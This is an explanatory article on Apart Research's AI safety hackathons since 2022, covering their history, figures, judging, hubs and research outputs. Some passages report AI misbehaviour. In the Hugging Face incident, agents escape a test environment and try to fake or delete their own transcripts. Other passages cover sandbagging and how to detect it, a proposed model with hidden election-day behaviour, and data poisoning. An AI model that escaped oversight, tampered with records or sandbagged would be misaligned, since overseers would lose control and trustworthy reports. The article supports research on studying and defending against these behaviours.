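# Apart Research's AI safety hackathons: Alignment Jams and Apart Sprints since 2022

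## What are Apart Research's hackathons, and how have they changed since 2022?

Apart Research is a nonprofit that runs weekend research hackathons on AI safety. Anyone may sign up. Participants form teams, pick a research question, work on it from Friday to Sunday and hand in a short report, often with code. Esben Kran founded the organisation in 2022, and it held its first hackathon that September. Apart called the events Alignment Jams in the early years and now calls them Apart Sprints, using "sprint" and "hackathon" interchangeably. According to its *About* page, Apart had counted more than 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects by October 2026.

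AI safety research studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, concedes in its *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024) that the term has no settled definition. "Alignment", which appeared in the hackathons' old name, is the narrower problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Many teams at Apart's events work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Josh Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described it on a Lawfare podcast as trying to understand how a model is "doing what it's doing", almost step by step. Other teams write evaluations, which are systematic tests of what a model can do or tends to do. AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI.

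A software hackathon is a short contest in which small teams build a working prototype. Apart Research kept the deadline, judges and prizes, but asks for a piece of research instead of an app. In a late 2024 appeal for donations, it argued that hackathons produce results quickly on new topics because teams run pilot experiments during the weekend, whereas academics arrive at a workshop with experiments they have already run. The claim about speed seems right. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months later, Apart held a sprint on responding to such incidents. The sprint drew 234 entries, according to *Eight reports, one bar* by Schipper (2026), one of the judges.

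Apart also runs hackathons to find new researchers. An engineer can try safety research for a weekend without leaving a full-time job, and Apart can decide whom to support further based on their work rather than their CV. Renan Araujo, who had run one of the hackathons for about 30 people through a Brazilian talent programme, praised the format as a way of finding talent in a comment on Apart Research's 2023 grant application. He was less sure about the quality of the output, and wondered whether Apart put too much weight on publishing it.

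### The first hackathon and its three tests

The idea came from *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models*, a May 2022 blog post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2022). Shlegeris started with the common comparison of interpretability to neuroscience, since both look inside the thing that does the thinking. Psychologists, by contrast, mostly learn about people by watching what they do. Shlegeris wanted more people to study language models that way, as "black boxes", and thought that getting very good at it might be a slightly odd but useful way to build skills for alignment research.

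Apart turned the suggestion into an event, the Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon. It announced the hackathon in a post dated 12 September 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community publishes. Kran repeated the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum three days later, and the weekend event began on 30 September.

Apart put the event together mostly from existing tools. Participants signed up on itch.io, a site where independent developers sell video games and hold "game jams", contests to make a game in a few days. Kran had co-founded an indie game studio, according to the biography in Apart Research's *Esben Kran*, which may explain the choice of site and perhaps the word "jam". Groups of two to six met in Gathertown, an online meeting space. Apart gave them credits for OpenAI's models, pointed them to an open model from the research collective EleutherAI,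 and supplied starter scripts. Participants who needed a research question could look through AI Safety Ideas, a website of research proposals that Apart was then building. On the last day, each group was to present its results to a jury in under five minutes.

The weekend was also a trial of the format. Apart wanted to learn whether a hackathon could:

1. provide real research results and ideas;
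2. increase participants' confidence in doing research;
3. offer a scalable way into the alignment community, through work on interesting and well-defined problems.

Apart did not set a numerical threshold for success on any of these. It wrote only that it expected to repeat the event with other research agendas if the event succeeded.

*Results from the language model hackathon* (Kran, 2022) reported on 10 October that fifteen participants had submitted seven projects. One finding was that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, became less truthful when a prompt also asked it to be friendly. The seven small experiments are some evidence on the first question, but one event with fifteen people could hardly settle the third, whether the format scales. Apart announced its second hackathon on 28 October.

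Apart wrote in the 2023 grant application that the Alignment Jam hackathons began in November 2022, although it had already used that name for the September event. The writer probably had the second hackathon in mind, which Kran hosted that November with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. It drew 25 entries, according to the itch.io page for Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon*, and so looked much more like the start of a series. The discrepancy leaves it unclear whether the 13 hackathons Apart claimed in the same application include the first one.

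### From Alignment Jams to Apart Sprints

The events were probably renamed from Alignment Jams to Apart Sprints between mid-2023 and mid-2024, though the exact date is unclear. In March 2023 Kran was still sending readers to alignmentjam.com, and that year's grant application uses the old name throughout. By February 2024 Kran's links led to Apart's main website. A June 2024 post reports on a "Research Sprint", and the LessWrong description of Apart, which Kran last edited on 18 July 2024, uses the name Apart Sprints.

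The reason for the name change is also uncertain. Apart Research may have dropped "alignment" because it poorly describes the sprints, which the organization's GitHub profile says are for "AI security and governance". But the subjects had begun to widen well before the name changed. Apart ran an AI governance hackathon as an Alignment Jam in the spring of 2023. Apart lists its events under "Sprints" but still titles many of them hackathons.

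The change in who chose the topics was bigger than the change of name. Grants had funded part of the series, including two totalling $130,050 for four hackathons, recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In 2023 Apart asked donors for another $50,000 to hold five more on topics it had chosen itself, ranging from evaluations to safety standards. Kran later told those donors that Apart had continued by partnering with existing AI safety institutions, and that the donors' money had gone partly to hackathons the partners had not fully funded.

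One partner, METR, is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and it needed a large stock of tasks to test them on. In March 2024, Apart and METR held a hackathon in which 168 participants produced 230 ideas for tasks, 108 written specifications and 28 working implementations. Ideas take much less work than implementations, but Apart didn't distinguish between them when it appealed for donations in November 2025. It wrote of creating "hundreds of Tasks for METR", which is true only if an idea counts as a task.

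In that appeal, Apart presented the arrangement as a service in which an organisation can commission a hackathon, a research fellowship or both on a topic it cares about, and see which ideas and people turn up. The largest example took place that same weekend, run with BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches courses on AI safety. Apart called it the biggest AI safety hackathon to date, and reported over 1,000 participants, more than $20,000 in prizes, and 15 local groups meeting in person. BlueDot co-hosted major hubs in London and San Francisco. The event was officially recognised as a lead-up to the AI summit in India. Apart published these numbers before the weekend was over, so the participant figure cannot be a count of people who finished a project.

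Partnerships have since become the norm. In January 2026 Apart Research held a hackathon on technical tools for AI governance with Lucid Computing and the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation in Berkeley. The programme reflected the partners' interests. Verifying AI hardware was the first of its five tracks, or subtopics, and promising participants could go straight to interviews for hardware and network security jobs at Lucid Computing. Later that year, according to AI Safety México, Apart organised a Global South hackathon with collaborators in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. The French centre CeSIA was the partner for the September sprint on incident response. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), scheduled for 11 to 13 December with the security lab Abarian, is about telling an AI agent that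 acts on its own from one that a person is steering.

### A new chief executive and a wider organisation

Kran was chief executive in 2023 and, by late 2024, co-director with the physicist Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier. In mid-2025, with its funding about to run out, Apart Research listed Kran among its advisors. But in a reply to a supporter during the fundraiser, it said Kran had become chairman of the board and interim chief executive, whose main task was to find a replacement. Kran was also building Seldon, which Apart called its for-profit sister organisation.

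Kran's replacement as chief executive, Jaime Raldúa, came from Apart's staff. Raldúa, a machine learning engineer, appeared in the mid-2025 team list as a research engineer, and by November Apart was calling Kran its previous chief executive. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey* profile confirms that Raldúa is chief executive in 2026. Kran remains on the board, where Shlegeris, whose post inspired the first hackathon, now also has a seat.

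In November 2025 Apart introduced itself as an incubator of talent and research, with the hackathons as a broad entry point to longer programmes. In October 2026 it put its own research on harmful manipulation by advanced AI first, and the sprints and fellowships second. Consistent with that order, four of the eight people on its staff list are research scientists or evaluation engineers, while one coordinates the sprints and another leads the fellowship, in which selected researchers take a project on to publication.

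Grand Challenges, a further programme that Apart describes as research on "hard open problems in AI safety", is newer still. It appears in the site menu on the December sprint's page, last edited on 2 December 2026, but not on the page for the *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), last edited on 23 October. Apart has continued the sprints alongside these programmes, holding or scheduling one in each of September, November and December 2026.

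### How many people have taken part

All the running totals come from Apart, mostly from fundraising pages and descriptions of itself.

| Date | Participants | Hackathons | Submissions | Where Apart gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | 15 | 1 | 7 | Kran, results of the first event |
| 2023 | 900+ | 13 | 168 | Apart Research, grant application |
| Late 2024 | 2,100+ | 20+ | 350+ | Apart Research, appeal for donations |
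| Mid-2025 | 3,500+ | 42 | 485 | Apart Research, funding appeal; impact report for submissions |
| November 2025 | 5,000+ | 45 | 485 | Apart Research, appeal for donations |
| Early 2026 | 6,000+ | 55 | not given | Apart Research, event listing |
| October 2026 | 8,700+ | "50+" | 1,700+ | Apart Research, website |

The growth is real, but the figures in the columns are inconsistent. The number of hackathons roughly doubles between late 2024 and mid-2025, while Apart described them as monthly. It then rises by only three by November 2025, although Apart wrote that month that it had run five since June. It rises by another ten by the end of January 2026. After that, the total is given only as "50+", which is compatible with 55 but less precise, and it ought to be higher after most of another year of sprints.

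One possible cause is that Apart has counted different things at different times. In 2023 it distinguished its 13 hackathons from "over 69 events", evidently meaning the local and online gatherings that made up the hackathons. In early 2026 it reported 55 "events" in total, which must be a different unit because a running total can't fall.

The submissions column has a similar problem. Apart gave 485 reports for 42 hackathons and the same 485 for 45, so the November 2025 figure was presumably months old. If it was current, teams submitted more than 1,200 projects in the following eleven months, after fewer than 500 in three years. Some of that increase is real, since the Global South hackathon and the September 2026 sprint alone brought in 216 and 234. The rest may be earlier submissions that were counted late. Figures differ even within Apart's late 2024 appeal, which claimed more than 2,100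 participants in one place and more than 1,800 in another.

The total number of participants is the hardest figure to interpret, because Apart does not define "participant" where it gives the totals. At the first hackathon, the word meant people who had submitted something. The BlueDot figure was published mid-weekend, so it must mean people who had signed up or arrived. For the September 2026 sprint, Schipper gives 971 sign-ups against the 234 entries. Because entries come from teams, the share of people who submitted something is higher than the ratio of entries to sign-ups. If teams averaged two members, about half of those who signed up submitted something; if they averaged three, over 70 percent did.

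Among people who turn up, the share who submit a report can be high. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* gives a count of 33 people on the first day, 25 of whom submitted a report. This is limited evidence about other sites, because it covers one site with an organiser in the room and the count would leave out people who signed up online but never appeared.

The total also doesn't show whether people who took part in several hackathons were counted once or each time. Nora Petrova, an AI researcher whom Apart quotes in its 2024 appeal, took part in "a few" of them. The 8,700 is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of different people the sprints have reached, and it is probably close to the number of sign-ups.

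## How does a sprint weekend work, and who hosts, judges and pays?

Signing up for a sprint is free and doesn't commit anyone to finishing a project. Apart Research requires only a name, an email address and a location to sign up for December's online Agent Attribution Hackathon. People can also give their background in AI safety, from none to published work, and outline a project they would like to try.

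Teams then choose a track. The December sprint deals with incidents such as an agent slipping malicious code into an open-source project. If a person is directing the agent, responders can contact that person or take legal action, but an agent acting on its own calls for other measures. Teams can collect traces of real agent activity, simulate agents under different degrees of human control, or develop ways to tell whether a person is directing an agent. Apart leaves the method open but suggests some starting points, such as timing. An agent on its own tends to act at scheduled intervals, while a closely directed agent acts after a message has arrived and a person has had time to respond.

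Apart has long used starter code to help beginners get going. In advice to a Georgia Tech student group that had run an AI safety track at a campus hackathon, Kran wrote that participants should ideally be able to produce something worth submitting by copying the code and typing two commands, or by working through a ready-made notebook. Kran added that Apart rarely if ever sees anyone submit the starter code unchanged. Kran also recommended providing a clear report template and matching people without a team by their research ideas, which had worked better than matching them by background.

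The weekend opens on Friday with a talk. At a May 2024 hackathon on AI's risks to democracy, the talk began at 7 pm Central European time and teams started work at 8.30, according to the announcement, *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*. Teams had about 55 hours, until 4 am on Monday, and an award ceremony followed on Wednesday. People could join for only part of the weekend.

Mentors answer questions on the chat platform Discord and sometimes join calls with teams that need more help. Mentors do not have to be safety researchers. In *Join the AI testing hackathon*, an appeal for volunteers, the organisers also welcomed people who knew about programming, governance or networking.

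### How one winning team spent its time

Into AI Safety's podcast series *HACKATHON* follows a team that won first place at Apart's November 2023 hackathon on evaluations. The team's first recorded meeting, released as an episode in January 2024, ran for over an hour. Its reading list includes software for running evaluations and papers on how fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training.

By the second recorded meeting, the team had run some preliminary experiments but had not chosen a project. The episode's chapter times show about 18 minutes on a proposal to extend "locked models", 11 on another for "retroactive holdout datasets", and under four on the early results. The team seems to have chosen the proposal that got less time. According to *Hackathon and Staying Up-to-Date in AI*, their winning report was called "Detecting Implicit Gaming through Retrospective Evaluation Sets". A holdout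 set is a set of test questions that developers keep out of a model's training. Writing one retroactively can help show whether a model did well on a public test only because the questions were in its training data.

Exploring first and committing late fits Kran's reason for making sprints at least two days long. He told the Georgia Tech group that teams often have no working code, or even an idea, on Sunday morning and still hand in a project that wins the top prize. Apart's few one-day events had worked only for brainstorming.

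Kran also advised against longer events. Kran said that people with only the weekend free stay away because they expect to lose to those with spare weekdays, and that people given three weeks spend less time on their projects than people given a weekend. The Georgia Tech organisers replied that this matched their own experience, but they had worked with Apart on the event. Neither side gave figures, so this is the judgement of experienced organisers rather than a tested result.

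Submissions for the December sprint close at 11.59 pm on Sunday "Anywhere on Earth", which is just before noon on Monday in London. Each team uploads a PDF report and a short summary, says whether it wants to publish, and can attach code, slides and a recorded presentation. The form does not require teams to state how much of the report an AI model wrote.

### Prizes and sponsors

The December sprint has $8,000 in cash prizes across its three tracks. Every participant also gets $500 in credits from Adaption, which runs a platform for training custom models, and each member of a winning team gets $1,000 in credits. If a prize winner joined through a friend's personal link, the organisers also pay that friend the same amount.

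Prize money was scarcer in 2023. Apart Research budgeted $10,000 in prizes for five hackathons, or $2,000 each, in its grant application that year, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*. The largest item in the budget was $35,000 for the person who would run the hackathons.

Outside organizations provide much of the support for individual sprints. The December event's four sponsors are Adaption, the AI Alignment Foundation, White Circle and Redberry Labs. The last two sell tools for controlling or testing AI systems. Apart lists the sponsors without saying how much each one gives.

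More is known about the biosecurity hackathon that Apart held with BlueDot Impact and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub in April 2026. In *AIxBio Hackathon*, Kamil announced $4,000 in prizes, with sponsors paying $1,000 each for two of the four tracks. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey et al., 2026) gives a total of $6,000 and names a sponsor for every track. Each new sponsor probably added $1,000.

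The sponsors also supplied mentors and judges. A sponsor that funds and helps judge a track has some say over which work gets rewarded, but there is no evidence that this has skewed a result.

### How judges score the reports

For the first hackathon, in 2022, judges were to score each project from 1 to 10 on five criteria:

- alignment, meaning how much the result would inform the long-term alignment of language models
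- "AI psychology", meaning its value as a guide for that would-be field
- novelty
- generality, for example whether the team had tested hundreds of prompts or only one or two
- reproducibility

The alignment score counted twice. Suppose a project scored 7 on alignment, 6, 5 and 8 on the next three criteria, and 9 on reproducibility. The weighted total is 2 × 7 + 6 + 5 + 8 + 9 = 42, and dividing by the six weights gives 7.0, the same as a plain average of the five scores. If the alignment and reproducibility scores were swapped, the plain average would still be 7.0, but the weighted result would rise to 44/6, or about 7.3.

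By September 2026 Apart was asking judges to score each project from 1 to 5 on impact and innovation, quality of execution, and clarity of presentation. According to Schipper, who judged at that month's incident response sprint, a 3 means solid work for a competent team in a weekend. Apart expects no more than about 5 to 10 percent of projects to earn a 5 on any one score. Judges also write a critique, which the team receives without the judge's name. Apart has added the presentation score since 2022 and no longer scores reproducibility separately.

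Schipper received eight of the sprint's 234 entries to review. Apart estimated 20 to 30 minutes per report, including written feedback, or roughly three to four hours for all eight. Schipper found the estimate about right, and read seven reports in one long evening and the last the next day.

Schipper worried less about the time than about becoming more lenient along the way. Before opening the first report, Schipper copied out Apart's rubric word for word and wrote a list of questions, each of which could affect only one score. Every score also needed a one-sentence justification. A short script then compared the first four reports with the last four:

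| Score | Mean of all eight | First four | Last four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact and innovation | 2.75 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Execution | 2.38 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Presentation | 2.88 | 2.50 | 3.25 |

Schipper took the 0.75-point rise in presentation scores as a sign that standards had slipped. The rise alone is weak evidence for that, because the last four reports may have been clearer. It could also be chance, since 36 of the 70 ways to divide the eight scores into a first and a second four produce a gap of at least 0.75. Schipper got better evidence by rereading the first four reports and finding that two of the judgements held up and two had been too harsh.

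This judge was unusually careful but still misjudged two of eight reports on a first reading. Other judges' standards may well drift more without their noticing. A judge who reads eight reports sees only about 3 percent of the field, so differences between judges may also raise or lower a project's score. Apart may reduce this effect by giving a report to several judges, but it is unclear how many read each one. The scores can probably separate strong projects from weak ones, but they are much less reliable for choosing between two good projects when only one can win a prize.

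### What a hub adds

A hub gives participants a place to work together, while Apart runs the sprint itself. For a July 2025 sprint on physics and AI safety, a Toronto group offered a coworking space with coffee and tea, according to *Apart Research Hackathon AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*. Participants still had to register with Apart and give Toronto as their location. AI Safety South Africa's *AISSA x Apart Research Sprint* advertised lunch, snacks, a live screening of the Friday keynote, and a room open from 10 am to 3 pm on Saturday and Sunday. Hubs can be very small, and the AISSA event listing shows five people attending. In 2026 the hub in Santa Cruz, Bolivia, planned to stream Apart's talks and mentoring sessions, according to *Apart Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026).

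Early hosts said this division of labour saved them work. Erin Robertson, who hosted three of the hackathons at a community space in London, wrote in support of the 2023 grant application that the hackathons made it possible to run technical events without much effort to mentor attendees. In Brazil, Renan Araujo's talent programme had considered running its own hackathon. Araujo wrote that finding good research questions, speakers and mentors would have been too much work, and that Apart Research removed that obstacle.

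### The Bogotá hub

The Global South hackathon of June 2026 had 17 hubs, and the one in Bogotá is the best documented. Jose Gelves, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, began organising it six weeks beforehand and later described it in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. The hub had about 40 places, and 179 people applied. Gelves asked each applicant what problem they would work on and how they would start, and gave preference to people who had already engaged with AI safety. Gelves accepted about 60, expecting many to drop out.

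On Friday, 33 people came. A national election on Sunday kept some people away, but 24 were still working that day, and 12 stayed until 5 am to finish. 25 people submitted 11 projects.

The hub cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee. Apart paid about $3,030 and AI Safety Colombia, the group Gelves runs, paid the rest. Nearly half of the money went on food, and $528 went on a rented house where participants from other cities could sleep. The total excludes Gelves's unpaid time and the prizes, judging and online platform that Apart provided for all the hubs.

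The internet was unreliable and Gelves had secured no computing credits, so participants used their own mobile data and paid for their own GPU time. The opening session went poorly. Forming teams was confusing because nobody had published a list of who was coming, and one strong participant dropped out partly for that reason. The best technical mentors were available only online.

AI Safety México, which ran the hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara, spent much less, about $35 for each of its 65 attendees. Universities and government partners lent the venues, and six organisers spent about three months preparing. Both figures are far below the full cost of a hub because volunteers did so much of the work. Many participants in Mexico expected to build a product. The organisers learned this from a three-hour practice hackathon on the first day, early enough for mentors to steer teams towards research.

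Bogotá's results were outstanding. Its teams earned 4 of the 13 recognitions among all 216 submissions: two of the six winning places, worth $1,000 each, and two of the seven honourable mentions. Gelves published figures for all 17 hub cities, taken from Apart's announcements and its internal catalogue, and they put this in context:

| Location of team | Projects | Winners | Honourable mentions | In the top 20% by score |
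|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá hub | 11 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Other 16 hub cities | 118 | 0 | 3 | 24 |
| Elsewhere | 87 | 4 | 2 | about 13 |

The last row shows the totals minus the hub cities. Outside Bogotá, teams reported their own locations, so some teams in the middle row may have worked from home.

The number of winners is a poor way to compare hubs, because Apart chose winners by region, with three from Latin America, two from Asia-Pacific and one from Africa. Bogotá's two winners were competing for the three Latin American places. Bogotá still did well on the scores, which cover all regions. Six of its 11 projects were in the top fifth, compared with 20 percent of projects from the other hub cities, the share expected if location made no difference. New Delhi had the most projects, 21, but only two reached the top fifth.

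The honourable mentions did not simply follow the scores either, so Apart must have considered something else. The only project from Da Nang, in Vietnam, was in the top 5 percent and received nothing, while Ho Chi Minh City received a mention without any project scoring that high.

Gelves credits much of the hub's success to the house, the mentors and the application question. The question may matter most, since Bogotá could choose its participants from a large pool. Gelves says other hubs used Apart's standard registration, so stronger participants could explain much of the gap. Eleven projects are also few enough for luck to play a part, especially for the best of 17 hubs.

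### Hazardous projects

Open research contests can produce work that helps the wrong people. Apart Research acknowledged this risk in the 2023 application and wrote that it marked and retracted unsafe projects and talked to the teams about how to proceed. It reported "2 major cases until now" but did not describe them. Retraction is a limited safeguard because others may already have read or copied the work.

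The risk is greater when teams are asked to demonstrate a danger. Ideas for the May 2024 hackathon on democracy included a language model with hidden behaviour that activates on election day, and agents that skew opinion polls. The organisers also asked teams to propose countermeasures, and applied Apart's Responsible Disclosure Policy to the results.

According to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, reviewers for the April 2026 biosecurity hackathon were to check submissions before release for information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause harm. The organisers would hold back any code or data that made misuse easier. The organisers had also rejected proposed tracks in which teams would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures, and they scheduled a session on responsible disclosure. Rejecting a track is the stronger safeguard, because a review before release cannot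 stop a team from sharing its work elsewhere.

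## What research has come out of the weekends, and how does a project become a paper?

Most teams finish the weekend with a small experiment on one or two AI models. A few of these experiments have led to published papers, usually after months of further work.

### Early experiments on GPT-3

Three participants in the first hackathon studied friendliness and truthfulness in GPT-3 by testing it on false statements such as "Eggs are vegan". Their project was an early look at what researchers now call sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

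Another team worked on "hindsight neglect", a task in which a model judges whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. The prompt starts with solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so the outcome alone is enough to get them right. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. When the team added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, accuracy rose from 35 to 81 percent.

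A reader of the results liked the demonstration but did not yet find it surprising, because anything that interrupts the run of examples might stop the model from copying their misleading pattern, whether or not it makes the model reason. The reader suggested adding the phrase to every example as well, and separately replacing it with a random string. If a random string worked just as well, step-by-step reasoning would explain little of the effect. This is a good objection, and it could not be resolved with the weekend's data.

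A third team wrote 123 prompts asking for harmful advice. It rated 115 of the answers as dangerous, while OpenAI's interface flagged only 22. The team chose the prompts and rated the answers itself, so the exact proportions mean little, but the gap is too large for a few debatable ratings to explain.

### Interpretability

Two of the series' most productive ideas came from the second hackathon, in November 2022. One was from Alex Foote, who worked alone on neurons, the small units inside a language model that activate on some inputs and not others. Researchers often study a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most, but these texts can be long, and it may be unclear which part matters. Foote's program deleted words one at a time until it had the shortest text that still activated the neuron. It then used a second language model, BERT, to swap in plausible substitutes and recorded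 which swaps kept the activation high.

One neuron responded to the code for a figure reference in a scientific article. Its activation was 2.90 for several versions of the code but 0.04 for a version without the opening full stop and square bracket, so it evidently depended on those two characters.

Neel Nanda, who judged the event with Kran, loved the project but spotted a flaw. The model processes text from left to right, so a neuron's activation at one word cannot depend on the words after it. This made some of the changes Foote's program tried meaningless. Foote later wrote *Neuron to Graph* (2023) with Nanda, Kran and others. It describes a method for turning examples like these into a graph of what activates a neuron.

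The other idea came from Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, later Apart's co-director, and two teammates. They tested ROME, which changes a single fact in a language model by editing its weights, the numbers learned in training. After an edit that placed the Louvre in Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The team called such edits "loud facts". ROME's developers had a test for side effects, but it missed this one, so the team proposed a stricter test. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues developed the stricter test in *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (2023).

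Finding a flaw in someone else's test is a good weekend project because a few clear counterexamples are enough to show that the flaw exists. A general claim about how models work needs far more evidence.

Nanda worked with Apart on further interpretability events in 2023. The best-known result is "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2", by Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, which identified a single neuron that strongly influences whether GPT-2 writes "an". The post has 141 points on LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* page, the most of any post there. Points come from readers' votes and mainly measure interest, which the clever title may have increased.

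Apart later ran a hackathon on interpretability tools from the company Goodfire. In its November 2025 appeal, Apart wrote that the event put the tools "to the test", but the appeal included no findings.

### Evaluations and oversight

In December 2022, 34 people submitted 11 projects to a hackathon on testing AI models. One team looked for tasks on which larger versions of GPT-3 do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. It tested the models on counting letters, chaining premises and solving equations. In its summary, Apart Research reported inverse scaling on one task and a U-shaped curve on another, where performance fell as the models got larger and then recovered. But the judges credited the team with two "relatively good" cases of inverse scaling. They may have counted the U-shaped curve, which is a weaker result because the problem goes away in the largest models.

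"This Is Fine" received an honourable mention for a benchmark that measures how well models resist data poisoning, in which an attacker slips bad examples into the training data. The team trained models on wrong answers and gave better scores to those whose performance dropped more slowly. One reader pointed out that a model that always answers "42" would get the maximum score, since it can't learn anything, and proposed comparing how much a model learns from poisoned examples with how much it learns from good ones. That would be a better test, because resistance to poisoning is only useful in a model that can still learn.

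A hackathon in early 2023 was about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models that know more than their supervisors. In earlier experiments, people without expert knowledge had tried to get correct answers out of a stronger but unreliable model. Sophia Pung and Gabriel Mukobi replaced the people with a smaller language model, which questioned the larger one about 163 multiple-choice problems. The results were weak, but Gabriel Recchia, one of the judges, thought the direction was promising because experiments without human subjects would be much faster to run.

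The March 2024 event with METR was closer to contract work, since the main product was a set of tasks for METR's own tests. That June, Apart held a hackathon on detecting deception with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for it. For one of the 21 entries, Siddharth and Rakesh Reddy Bakkireddy looked for signs of lying without reading the answers. They collected 1,200 responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that deceptive ones took longer and used a different number of tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. A longer answer takes longer to write, so the extra time may reflect length more than deception.

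### Multi-agent systems and governance

Groups of AI agents can fail in ways that no single agent would, for example by colluding or by passing an attack from one to the next. Apart ran a hackathon on these problems with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems. Apart wrote that the hackathon's results contributed to a "high-profile report on Multi-Agent Risks", evidently *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Hammond and colleagues (2025). Apart did not specify which results, so it's hard to tell how much the hackathon contributed to the report.

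Participants in Apart's Swarm Alignment Hackathon in November 2026 could study a real case, the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a shared directory and turned it into a message board. Apart drew on two investigations to set the hackathon's four tracks. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files and found that agents had tried to fake or delete their own transcripts, succeeding with roughly 7 percent of them. The other investigation counted 7,905 agent names, because the agents kept renaming themselves. Teams could build safer test environments, study how groups of agents organise, find ways to give agents lasting identities, or develop monitors for a whole group. Apart does not seem to have announced the winning projects by early December.

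Less is known about what the governance events achieved. In March 2023, teams worked through case studies of how AI might develop and how to make that path safer. The January 2026 event was more technical. An international agreement to limit AI training would need a way to check that countries comply. The organisers argued in *The Technical AI Governance Challenge*, Apart Research's announcement for the London site, that people can already track AI hardware, and that training runs leave recognisable traces in how they use computing power. They thought practical tools were missing, and asked for open-source verification and monitoring software and compliance frameworks. A team could plausibly build a prototype in a weekend, but it would be only a first step, because a verification tool has to work against a government that is trying to evade it.

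### The path from weekend to paper

The projects above are mostly prizewinners, and the typical submission is weaker. Of the eight reports that Schipper judged in September 2026, only two "stood up properly", which Schipper considered normal for a weekend. Five scored below 3 for execution, where 3 means solid hackathon work.

Apart therefore takes only a minority of teams further. According to Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, an overview of its fellowships, the main route runs as follows:

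| Stage | Length | Who gets in | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | A weekend | Anyone | A short report |
| Studio: write-up | 2–3 weeks | Usually the top 5–20% of projects | A polished blog post or similar |
| Studio: proposal | About 5 weeks | Teams accepted on their write-up | A research proposal |
| Apart Fellowship | 12–24 weeks | Usually about 40% of Studio participants | A paper |

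A team's weekend report serves as its application. If invited to continue, the team has 13 to 15 days to improve the report. In *Blogpost Studio Application*, the instructions for this stage, Apart Research tells teams to compare their work with the most similar earlier research, run more samples and analyse the uncertainty in their results. It warns them against also trying to improve the method, because they are likely to take on too much. That is sensible advice for two weeks, but it means that flaws in an experiment's design may go uncorrected.

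Teams that continue then write a research proposal, possibly as part of a funding application. *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, Apart Research's guide for participants, allows about four weeks for this and describes the work as "self-driven". Staff offer feedback in a Discord voice channel, and participants fill in a short progress form each week. Reliable people whose proposal is unsuccessful may still be invited to join another team.

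Fellows work remotely for at least ten hours a week and become lead authors of the resulting papers. They get computing credits, travel support, help with grant applications and a research project manager, but normally no stipend. Apart Research relies mainly on the project managers and involves outside experts only lightly, so that a shortage of mentors doesn't limit the number of teams. As a result, newcomers get less advice from experts in their subject.

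Multiplying the two selection rates suggests that 2 to 8 percent of weekend projects reach the Fellowship. This estimate is rough because the first rate is for projects and the second is for people, and it is probably too high for the largest sprints. The top 5 to 20 percent of the 234 entries in September 2026 would be 12 to 47 teams, but only 45 people went through the Studio between December 2024 and November 2025, when Apart Research said it was operating at capacity.

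Apart had only the Fellowship in 2023, and added the Studio in late 2024 to make the process more efficient. On its page for the November 2026 hackathon, Apart promises selected teams a place in the Fellowship but doesn't mention the Studio, which may since have changed or closed. For 2026, Foresight Institute also lists an in-person version of the Fellowship in which researchers work full-time for six to eight weeks.

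Some researchers now join Apart's fellowships without attending a hackathon. In partnered fellowships, which last about 16 weeks, an outside organisation sets the research agenda and Apart handles the administration. In *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship*, Apart Research invited people to apply directly for one such programme, run with Atlas Computing, on checking that software does what its users need. As these programmes grow, a paper by an Apart fellow becomes weaker evidence that the hackathons produce papers.

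### How the sandbagging project became a paper

The best-documented case of a weekend project becoming a publication began at the June 2024 deception hackathon. Cameron Tice and four teammates worked on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging could keep testers from finding a dangerous ability.

The team added random noise to the model's weights. In simplified form, each weight *w* becomes *w* + *σε*, where *ε* is a random number and *σ* sets the strength of the noise. The tester raises *σ* step by step and gives the model the same test each time. An ordinary model's score falls as the noise damages it. A sandbagging model has to both work out the right answer and avoid giving it. The team expected the noise to disrupt the avoidance first, so that the score would rise before it fell.

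In an invented example with four answers per question, guessing scores 25 percent. As noise is added, an honest model's score might fall from 70 percent towards 25, while a sandbagging model's score might rise from 10 percent to 55 before falling. The peak of 55 percent would show hidden ability because it is well above the score for guessing. A rise to only 25 percent would still be suspicious, but it wouldn't reveal the model's real ability, since the noise might simply have turned deliberate mistakes into guesses.

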